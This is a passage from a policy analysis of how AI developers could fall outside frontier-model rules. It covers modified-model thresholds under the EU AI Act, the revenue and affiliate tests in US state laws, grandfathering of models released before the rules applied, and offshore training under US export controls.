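If company C then raises the first score by another 0.5, its version is 2.0 away from A's. The total is the same whether a regulator compares the first and last versions or adds up the steps, as long as no later change reverses an earlier one. A regulator that measured from the original model could therefore catch a large change that several companies made in small steps.

The other method compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each answer in a multiple-choice test, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

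similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If observed agreement is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.5, the similarity is 0.6. This method can detect changes in a narrow field, but the result depends heavily on the choice of test questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability scores because general-purpose models are meant to handle a wide range of tasks.

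But capability scores could miss the hate-speech chatbot, since fine-tuning might make a model more willing to produce abuse without changing its capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest measuring both, but leave the method for future work. They also don't say how large a change should make a model count as new, which they regard as a policy decision.

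Testing behaviour would give companies less certainty than a compute limit. B can estimate before training whether it will use more than a third of A's compute, but it can measure the change in behaviour only afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can reliably limit in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt one will appear soon. They therefore also consider compute and the amount of training data as cheaper substitutes for full testing, and propose experiments to test how well these predict changes in behaviour.

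## Company size tests and affiliates in US state laws

The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to providers of any size. California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they reserve most of the duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer can therefore avoid most of the duties in these states without changing its model, as long as its revenue, as the law counts it, does not exceed that amount.

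### Three nearly identical laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. New York rewrote its RAISE Act along the same lines in *S. 8828*. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses much of the same wording.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
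| Later training | Adds "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" | Same | Same |
| Starting a run | Enough, if the developer "intends to use" that much compute | Same | Covers whoever "initiates the training", without mentioning intent |
| Company size | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Same | Same |
| Affiliates' revenue | Included | Included | Included |
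| Meaning of "person" | Not among the Act's definitions | Includes joint ventures and groups "acting in concert" | Same as New York |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempts those in the state for academic research on AI | No exemption |

A company that meets the compute test is a "frontier developer", and one that also meets the revenue test is a "large frontier developer". Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a short report on each new frontier model, with basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Illinois requires them to have a yearly independent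 audit as well. In all three states, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't get under the threshold by treating them as separate projects. But the Acts don't mention synthetic data. Suppose the developer in the earlier worked example had used ten times as much compute at every stage. Pre-training and reinforcement learning would come to 9.2 × 10^25 operations, and generating private synthetic data would add 2.2 × 10^25. The model would be over the threshold only if the synthetic data counted. The definition lists what the total "shall include", so it could cover other items, but the Acts have nothing like the Commission's annex to settle whether synthetic data is one of them.

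In California and New York, a developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations. The Illinois definition is less explicit, and a developer might argue that its model isn't a frontier model until the run passes the threshold. That argument seems weak, because the word "initiates" in the definition would then add nothing to "trains".

### Being small on paper

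Holding down revenue to stay below $500 million would rarely make sense. A company on course for $800 million would have to turn away $300 million of business to avoid publishing a framework, something the California Legislature found the major developers already did voluntarily. Having a different company train the model would cost much less.

Some developers fall below the revenue threshold without trying to. Money from investors isn't normally revenue, so a start-up could raise $3 billion, train a frontier model, sell nothing and still not be a large frontier developer. At the price Heim and Koessler assume, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, which such a company could easily afford.

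The test also lags behind a company's growth because it uses the previous year's revenue. A company with revenue of $200 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

### A subsidiary with no revenue

Suppose a group earns $2 billion a year, all of it through a sales subsidiary. Another subsidiary, the lab, trains the group's models and has no revenue. Training its latest model took 2 × 10^26 operations, which cost about $140 million at the same price.

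The lab's own revenue is small, but all three Acts add the revenue of its affiliates, meaning anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" it. The parent controls both the lab and the sales company, so both companies' revenue counts. This brings the lab's revenue for the test to $2 billion and makes it a large frontier developer in all three states.

The group couldn't change this by adding holding companies between the parent and the lab, because the definition covers indirect control. Splitting the sales among ten companies with $200 million each wouldn't help either, because the test adds their revenue together.

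A group closer to the limit might dispute how its revenue should be counted. If its companies earn $450 million from outside customers and charge one another a further $100 million, the group's consolidated revenue is $450 million, but the separate companies' revenues add up to $550 million. The Acts refer to "gross revenues" without specifying which total to use.

None of the three Acts has a clause on corporate form like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. How they treat more loosely connected companies therefore depends on a few definitions, especially on what "control" means.

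### Joint ventures

Suppose instead that the group and an unrelated company with $3 billion in revenue each own half of the lab, and neither can make decisions for it without the other. The Acts don't define control. If control means the power to direct the lab alone, neither owner has it, and the lab is a frontier developer with no revenue and no affiliates.

California could argue that the owners control the lab jointly, or that each owner is itself a frontier developer because it "initiated the training". The second argument would be strong if the owners had decided to train the model and set its size, but weak if the lab's managers had made those decisions.

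New York and Illinois could also argue that the lab and its two owners are a single developer with $5 billion in revenue, because a "person" under their laws can be a group acting in concert. It is unclear how much cooperation this requires. Every developer cooperates with its suppliers, so a court would probably look for evidence that the owners had planned the training together.

Companies that train a model one after another might avoid even the lighter duties. Suppose companies A and B from the previous section used ten times the compute, so that A trains a model with 9.0 × 10^25 operations and B adds 2.9 × 10^25. The total is 1.19 × 10^26, which makes the finished model a frontier model if A's run counts as the original training run. But in California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Neither company did,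 so the frontier model could have no frontier developer.

A state could argue that B used A's compute by building on A's model, but that stretches the wording. The Illinois definition doesn't specify whose compute must pass the threshold, so it is more likely to cover B. If A and B had planned the work together, New York and Illinois could also treat them as one person.

The same wording protects ordinary customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other companies' models aren't frontier developers under New York law.

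### A start-up that depends on a large customer

Suppose the lab is an independent start-up with $50 million in revenue. A cloud company with $100 billion in revenue owns 30% of it, supplies all its chips and is its biggest customer. The start-up could hardly train a frontier model without the cloud company, but it counts as small under the size test unless the cloud company controls it.

The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes affiliates under SB 53 as "potentially including major investors". Whether an investor counts as an affiliate depends largely on its rights. US securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, a contract or other means. If a court borrowed that definition, the right to appoint most of the board would amount to control, and a veto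 over training runs might. A cloud company that supplied the chips probably wouldn't have control, even though it could stop the training by withdrawing them.

The way the start-up pays for computing can also affect whether it counts as a large developer. If the cloud company provides $600 million of computing in return for shares, the start-up has received an investment. If it provides the same computing in return for using the model, the start-up has probably earned $600 million in revenue, which would make it a large developer even without counting any affiliate's revenue.

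The ownership statements in New York and Illinois would help regulators check these relationships, since privately held companies must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more. But only large frontier developers have to file them. A start-up that considers itself small doesn't file, so the regulator doesn't automatically receive the ownership information it would need to challenge that classification.

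### Selling a finished model

A company can sell a model after training it, or sell the subsidiary that trained it. If a buyer with $2 billion in revenue acquires the subsidiary, the two become affiliates and the subsidiary becomes a large developer, at the latest when the buyer's revenue counts for the preceding year. A buyer that acquires only the model isn't a frontier developer, because it hasn't trained anything.

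The sale itself would usually require the lab to publish its transparency report by the time it handed the model over, because all three Acts define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for uses that include modification and copying. An exception applies if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, which might cover a sale to a buyer that planned to continue the training.

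After the sale, the buyer could release the model without a report or a risk framework of its own. The lab must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but it could argue that the model is no longer its own, and it may not know what the buyer does with the model. If the lab was small, these Acts don't require anyone to assess the model's catastrophic risks, even though a large company now sells it.

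The buyer would be in a weaker position if it had ordered the model in advance, because it might have initiated the training. The EU rules similarly distinguish commissions from licences.

New York and Illinois require a large developer to renew its ownership statement whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The renewed statement alerts the regulator to the sale, but it doesn't make the buyer a frontier developer.

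### What New York dropped

New York's legislature originally passed a different test in June 2025. That text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares this text with California's.

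At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would have exempted some models above the compute threshold, and more each year as computing became cheaper. But the test would have made the lab in the first example a large developer, whatever its revenue and whoever owned it, because its model cost $140 million. The joint venture would also have been a large developer. A cost test would cover the start-up with free chips only if it counted computing at market prices.

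The June text also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million, which is about 7 × 10^24 operations at the same price. The distilled model in the earlier EU example took 1.14 × 10^25 operations, or about $8 million. It would have counted as a frontier model in New York if its teacher had been one, even though it used only about a ninth of the compute threshold.

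The $5 million minimum would have kept very small models from being covered just because their teacher's compute counted toward them. The 3-billion-parameter phone model described earlier would have cost about $25,000, far below that minimum. The definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B* also required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger model, so developers of weaker students could have argued that it didn't cover their models.

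The total spending test mattered only for distilled models, because any other frontier model cost more than $100 million by definition. A company that spent $8 million on one distilled model wouldn't have been a large developer, but a company with 13 such models would have been, because its spending would have totaled $104 million.

Under the June text, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model to a buyer and kept none for itself, the buyer replaced it as the large developer. Another clause covered companies that hadn't yet finished a model. In a comment on Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a reader quotes that clause as applying to anyone who "sets out to train" a frontier model that would make them a large developer.

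Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text kept the compute threshold and still applies when training begins, but it dropped the cost tests, the distillation rule and the transfer of duties to a buyer. Its only remaining provision on sales is the renewed ownership statement.

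Hochul said she wanted to bring the Act closer to SB 53, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Companies that operate in both states can comply more easily if the rules match. Industry groups had also campaigned against the original text. The AI Alliance's *RAISE Act Campaign* warned that it would have a "chilling effect" on open-source developers, start-ups and researchers, and noted that it covered distilled models. California had no distillation rule, so aligning the two laws was enough to remove New York's.

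### The case for sparing smaller companies

The reason given in SB 53's findings for limiting the law's reach is "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a good argument for a compute threshold, which already exempts companies whose models are far behind the leaders'. It is less convincing for the revenue test, because the companies exempted by revenue alone have trained models above the threshold.

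A better argument is that a company with little income may struggle to pay for risk assessments, audits and legal advice, and the lighter duties still give the state some information about the company's models. A revenue test is also practical, because a company knows each January whether it met the test in the previous year, while the cost of a training run may be uncertain until the run ends. Outsiders can look up a listed company's revenue, though not usually a private company's.

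The $500 million figure was partly a political compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase from $100 million among the changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns". Under the $100 million threshold, a start-up with a frontier model and $150 million in revenue would have been a large developer.

A revenue test is a poor way to exempt universities. A big research university can receive well over $500 million a year, so if tuition and grants count as revenue, it would be a large developer in California or Illinois once it trained a frontier model. New York exempts accredited universities in the state directly, but only to the extent that they do academic research on AI, so the exemption shouldn't protect a company that pays a university to train a commercial product.

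The main objection to company size tests is that a model's dangers don't depend on its developer's revenue. A start-up's frontier model could help someone carry out a cyberattack just as well as an equally capable model from a large company. The California Legislature partly conceded this in another finding, where it said that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

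California has made it harder to quickly change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General do this by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. New York's enforcement office can make rules to implement that state's Act, so it could at least clarify what counts as control or acting in concert.

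## Releasing models before the rules apply

A developer can also release its model before the law takes effect, without changing the model, its compute count or the company's structure. New laws often exempt existing products or give them more time to comply, which is called grandfathering. The AI Act gives existing general-purpose models two years.

### The dates in the EU

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission couldn't fine anyone until 2 August 2026.

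| First release in the EU | Duties apply from | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | Release | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 or later | Release | Release |

The date of training doesn't matter. A model that finished training in June 2025 but reached EU customers on 3 August falls in the second row. If such a model carried systemic risk, the European Commission expected the company to notify the Commission by mid-August 2025, even if the company was still training or planning the model. It invited companies that expected trouble complying to explain how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration to those that had never released a model with systemic risk.

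Providers in the second row had legal duties for up to a year before they faced any penalty. The guidelines say the Commission will fine providers "who are not fully compliant on that date", meaning 2 August 2026. A provider that had ignored its duties for months but complied by then probably faced little risk of a fine. For a company willing to do that, releasing a model before August 2025 delayed the deadline for avoiding fines by only one year, from August 2026 to August 2027.

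### New releases of old models

The guidelines apply the delay to an earlier model "throughout [its] entire lifecycle". They also treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a version released in 2026 could count as released in 2024 if an earlier version from the same run came out then.

DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, is a clear example because DeepSeek explained how it made the model. It took the base model behind V3, released in December 2024, and trained it on about 840 billion more tokens. By the usual formula:

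6 × (37 × 10^9) × (840 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 6% of V3's original pre-training compute. Under the guidelines, V3.1 counts as the same model as V3, so DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply for both.

The delay could matter more when a later version crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer released the 70-billion-parameter model in June 2025, after 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and added 4 × 10^24 in 2026. The total is 1.03 × 10^25, so the model is now presumed to carry systemic risk. Article 111(3) delays "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without distinguishing between them, so the developer could claim it needn't test the model for systemic risks until August 2027. The Commission could reply that the delay exists to protect past work, and that this developer chose to train the model further when it already knew the rules. The guidelines don't discuss such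 a case.

A developer that claims an older model's release date for its successor is treating the two as the same model. The successor's count then includes all compute used since the start of pre-training, so the developer can't also restart the count to stay under the threshold.

Lawyers noticed the uncertainty early. Technology's Legal Edge warned that the guidelines were ambiguous about grandfathering, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advised companies to work out which of their models benefit from the delay. Erben and colleagues, using OpenAI as their main example, had already pointed to a technical reason for the difficulty, which is that developers update their models so often that new models are increasingly hard to distinguish from modified ones.

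### Was GPT-5 a new model?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. If it was a new model, OpenAI immediately had to produce the documents that the Act requires, including a public summary of the training data on the Commission's template.

The summary is the easiest of these to check, and critics soon noticed that it was missing. *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*, an article of uncertain origin, says that Euractiv reported its absence that same August. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that the document OpenAI published with the model had only one sentence about training data, which mentioned public information from the internet, material from partners, and data from users and human trainers. Open Future, a European think tank, thought this fell far short of the template and suggested that OpenAI, Google and Mistral were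 "effectively buying time" until the Commission could fine them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz similarly presumed in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI were exploiting the period before enforcement.

Neither article discusses whether GPT-5 could have inherited an older model's date. OpenAI's customer help page, *EU AI Act*, doesn't either, though it says the company publishes summaries for its general-purpose models.

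The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin catalogues these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. In December 2026, the catalogue listed 80 summaries that the lab had found and 46 models that it thought should have one but didn't. GPT-5 is on neither list. The lab doesn't say why, but it may have decided that GPT-5 has until 2027, since it left models with that deadline out of an earlier count. It lists Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss as missing summaries, though both came out two days before GPT-5. Anthropic could argue that Opus 4.1 is a later version of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025.

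OpenAI has been clearer about GPT-5's successors. Developers filling in the template must state whether a model depends on an earlier one, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that GPT-5.2 "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". It also states that the summary covers later releases in the same lifecycle. OpenAI therefore treats GPT-5.2 as the start of a new model, even though it used GPT-5 to generate some of the training data. In a summary for GPT-5, OpenAI would also have to state whether that model depends on an earlier one.

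Without that answer, outsiders can't tell which of these histories is correct:

- OpenAI carried out a new pre-training run for GPT-5 and first sold the result on 7 August. The duties then applied at once.
- OpenAI built GPT-5 on the pre-training run of a model it already sold in the EU, such as GPT-4o. Under the guidelines, it would then have until August 2027.
- OpenAI used an older pre-training run that it had never turned into a product. GPT-5 would then be new, because nothing from that run was on the market before the cut-off.

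GPT-5 might combine these histories. At launch, OpenAI described it as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. The two models needn't share a pre-training run. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5's low training compute doesn't rule out either history, since a developer can save compute by reusing an old run or by doing a smaller new one.

The dates on OpenAI's later summaries suggest that the start of enforcement mattered more to the company than the start of the duties. The table also draws on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

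| Model | On the EU market | Date of summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days after release |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 97 days after release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 1 day before release |

These are the dates of the latest updates, so OpenAI could have posted the first two summaries a little earlier. But both are still marked as the first version, and Blankvoort and colleagues had found no summaries from OpenAI by March.

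Other providers also waited. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) found 39 by 7 August, and the number doubled by December. Some of the increase reflects new models and better searching, but the deadline for fines probably explains much of the rest.

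The lab has also encountered the lifecycle problem with newer models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary might be enough if Luna is the base for Sol, but the lab is inclined to treat them as separate models because both are advanced enough to pose systemic risk.

### Whether releases clustered before the deadline

If developers had rushed to release models before the cut-off, we would expect many releases in late July 2025 and few in August. This table lists 19 prominent language models and major updates by announcement date.

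| Period in 2025 | Releases |
|---|---|
| June | o3-pro (10), Magistral Medium (10), Gemini 2.5 Pro, full release (17) |
| 1–18 July | Grok 4 (9), Kimi K2 (11) |
| 19 July – 1 August | Qwen3-235B update (21), GLM-4.5 (28), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August) |
| 2–15 August | Claude Opus 4.1 (5), gpt-oss-120b (5), GPT-5 (7), Mistral Medium 3.1 (12) |
| 16–31 August | DeepSeek-V3.1 (21) |
| September | Qwen3-Max preview (5), Kimi K2 update (5), Grok 4 Fast (19), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29), DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (29), GLM-4.6 (30) |

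There is no sign that developers rushed to release models before the cut-off. Eight of the releases came in the 62 days before it and 11 in the 60 days after. Three came in the two weeks before it and four in the two weeks after. A different choice of models would change the counts, and some models may have reached the EU later than other markets, but neither is likely to produce a large cluster of releases in July.

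The three American releases between 5 and 7 August are the most informative. OpenAI and Anthropic released these models less than a week after the cut-off, when releasing them slightly earlier might have given the companies two more years to comply. Either they couldn't release the models sooner or they didn't think it was worth doing. Competition explains the dates better than the cut-off does, since the two companies are close rivals and each had a reason to release its models as soon as they were ready.

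Competition could also explain the July releases, since three of the four came from Chinese developers that were competing closely with one another. These developers are unlikely to have planned around the EU's deadline, because in August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab could find a training-data summary from only one Chinese provider.

This doesn't prove that grandfathering had no effect on developers. They had little reason to hurry, since they faced no fines for a year. Also, most of the releases after the cut-off were updates of models already out, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so their developers may be able to claim the delay anyway.

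### Start dates in the US states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law includes a two-year delay like the EU's. How far they apply to existing models varies from duty to duty.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company that finished training in 2025 is covered. It must report serious incidents involving its frontier models, including the older ones, and if it is a large developer, its risk framework must cover them too. But it has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer that released its model in December 2025 therefore doesn't have to publish one for that model unless it substantially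 modifies it, and the Act doesn't define how much change counts as substantial.

New York and Illinois also require the report for new models. A developer would gain little by rushing out a model just before New York's rules take effect, because it would still have to publish a nearly identical report for California.

### Timing a release around a threshold change

Developers can also time a release around a change in the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose reviewing the threshold regularly, with continuing assessment by regulators and experts. This would keep it up to date, but developers could plan around predictable reviews.

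Suppose the Commission announces that the threshold will rise from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in three months, and a developer has just finished a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. (The European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to such a change, so developers would get some warning.) The developer could avoid the systemic-risk duties by waiting to release the model. If the model would earn $2 million a month, as assumed earlier, the delay would cost the developer $6 million in income. If it would earn $50 million a month, the delay would cost $150 million, and the developer would almost certainly release the model at once.

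The higher threshold would presumably also exempt models already on the market, so a developer that didn't wait would have the extra duties for only three months. That weakens the reason to wait but doesn't remove it, because much of the expense of testing and securing a model comes before its release.

If the Commission lowered the threshold and exempted existing models, developers would instead have a reason to release early. The Commission could discourage both kinds of timing by giving less notice, but that would make planning harder for companies that weren't trying to avoid the rules.

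### Why existing models get more time

The main argument for grandfathering is that companies need to know what the law requires before they can comply. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, but much of the practical detail came shortly before the duties began. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, the code of practice appeared on 10 July 2025, the guidelines on 18 July and the template for training-data summaries on 24 July, which gave providers nine days to use the template. Without the delay for older models, some providers might have withdrawn them from the EU, leaving companies that had built products on them without a replacement.

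The guidelines also don't require a provider to retrain a model released before the cut-off, or to make it "unlearn" data, where this isn't possible for past actions or would be a disproportionate burden. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that can't find some of the information for the summary despite its best efforts can say so and explain why.

These allowances handle the problem of past training well, but they weaken the case for delaying other duties. A provider that can leave gaps in its summary doesn't need two years to start reporting serious incidents or protecting its model against theft. A better rule would delay only the duties that depend on old records. SB 53 makes a similar distinction, requiring incident reports for existing models but not new transparency reports.

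Many of the models on the market in July 2025 will probably be gone by August 2027, so the two-year delay will in effect exempt them permanently. The fixed end date mainly prevents developers from updating an old model indefinitely without complying.

The Act takes the opposite approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 111(2), most systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt indefinitely unless their design changes significantly. Combining the two approaches would make the delay for general-purpose models harder to abuse, because it would end in August 2027 or at the first significant change, whichever came sooner.

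The Commission would then have to decide what counts as a major change. It could use the one-third criterion it applies to companies that modify other developers' models. The extra pre-training for DeepSeek-V3.1, at about 6%, would be well below that, but the developer that added 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP model would exceed it and lose the delay. The criterion would miss powerful changes that take little compute, as it does for companies that modify other developers' models.

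Legislators could also prevent a last-minute rush by protecting only models that were already on the market when they adopted the law. For the AI Act, that cutoff would have been June 2024, so companies would have gained nothing by rushing to release models in July 2025. But it would have given no extra time to companies that released models in the year after the cutoff, before the Commission had told them what a training-data summary should contain.

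## Training abroad and the reach of national rules

A developer could also train in another country, without changing its model or its compute count. Chinese developers have shown that this is practical by training models in Southeast Asia on Nvidia chips they couldn't import. US export rules mostly allowed this until November 2026. But those rules limit access to chips, whereas a threshold on training compute may apply wherever the chips are.

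### Chinese training in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies were already renting a lot of computing power abroad by January 2025. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from that month, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also thought ByteDance and other Chinese companies were responsible for much of the data-centre building in Malaysia.

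Offshore training grew after April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 chip. That November, the Financial Times cited two people with direct knowledge in reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to DZRH News' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025). Accounts of the report differ over the chips. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, describes clusters of H100- and A100-family chips in Singapore and Malaysia, while Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) says the servers ran on H20s, which are far slower.

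The Wall Street Journal reported a smaller case the same month, in which an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use them in Jakarta.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The estimate covers all AI computing, including running finished models.

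Moving a training run is fairly easy once the chips are available. The 15 trillion tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take up roughly 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. The finished model would take up about 140 gigabytes.

### Which arrangements were legal

US export controls restricted where a seller could ship a chip, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that they did not cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A Malaysian company could therefore buy H100s lawfully and rent them to a customer in Shenzhen.

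Sellers needed a licence to supply the same chips to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, because the requirement covered any company that was headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent was.

Large leases were riskier than companies may have realised. In November 2026 the Bureau said that an existing rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the computing. The Bureau also encouraged companies to report their own violations. An exporter could therefore supply a data centre that planned to rent 40% of its capacity to Alibaba, but needed a licence if the share was 60%. Companies that had relied on the earlier advice may well dispute this reading of the rule.

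In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, said that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". If Moonshot bought the servers, the seller needed a licence, but the arrangement may have been lawful if Moonshot rented part of someone else's data centre. Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen, in *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, report that the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's claims "entirely unfounded". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that US officials had spent months examining whether companies were shipping advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and that a memo in May had reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies.

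US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. They suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Singapore and Malaysia have opened inquiries too.

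DeepSeek mostly stayed out of the move to train abroad. Jacobs says it had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to keep training in China. But HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* cites a December 2025 report in The Information that DeepSeek had developed a new model on thousands of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia called such claims "far-fetched". If the report is right, this was evasion, whereas an offshore lease within the rules was avoidance.

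### Early attempts to close the gap

The US government tried several times to control rented computing before November 2026.

In January 2024 the Bureau proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden order's provisional test for such models was more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 101,000 H100s. As with the 2022 chip rule, a model had to meet both conditions, so a developer could have stayed outside the test by using a smaller cluster for longer. The Bureau hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The rule would have done little about Malaysian companies with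 their own chips, because it covered only American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was far broader. It sorted countries into tiers and would have extended licensing for advanced chips to most of the world. Jacobs says it would have treated leasing restricted computing to Chinese customers abroad as a violation. It also controlled exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some trained abroad on American chips. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Bureau didn't formally rescind it until November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

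The guidance the Bureau issued in its place that May was much narrower. It warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies and that those models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial chatbots, so Alibaba and ByteDance could keep renting chips abroad.

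Congress also considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over cloud access to restricted chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not acted on it as of that November, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released a rule, effective 19 November, that does much of what the bill was meant to allow. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, measured as in the chip rules. The limit also covers companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation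 that the limit equals about 750 H100s.

This is a limit on speed, but we can convert it into training compute. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier:

750 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At that speed, a developer would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. It could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run, which used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in a little over four months. The 8,000-chip cluster in the earlier example is more than ten times the limit.

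A developer might respond by renting 700 chips at each of several data centres. The Bureau therefore adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole". Two sites that share a single training run should meet that description. It is less clear whether two sites are linked if a developer generates synthetic data at one, copies it to the other and trains there.

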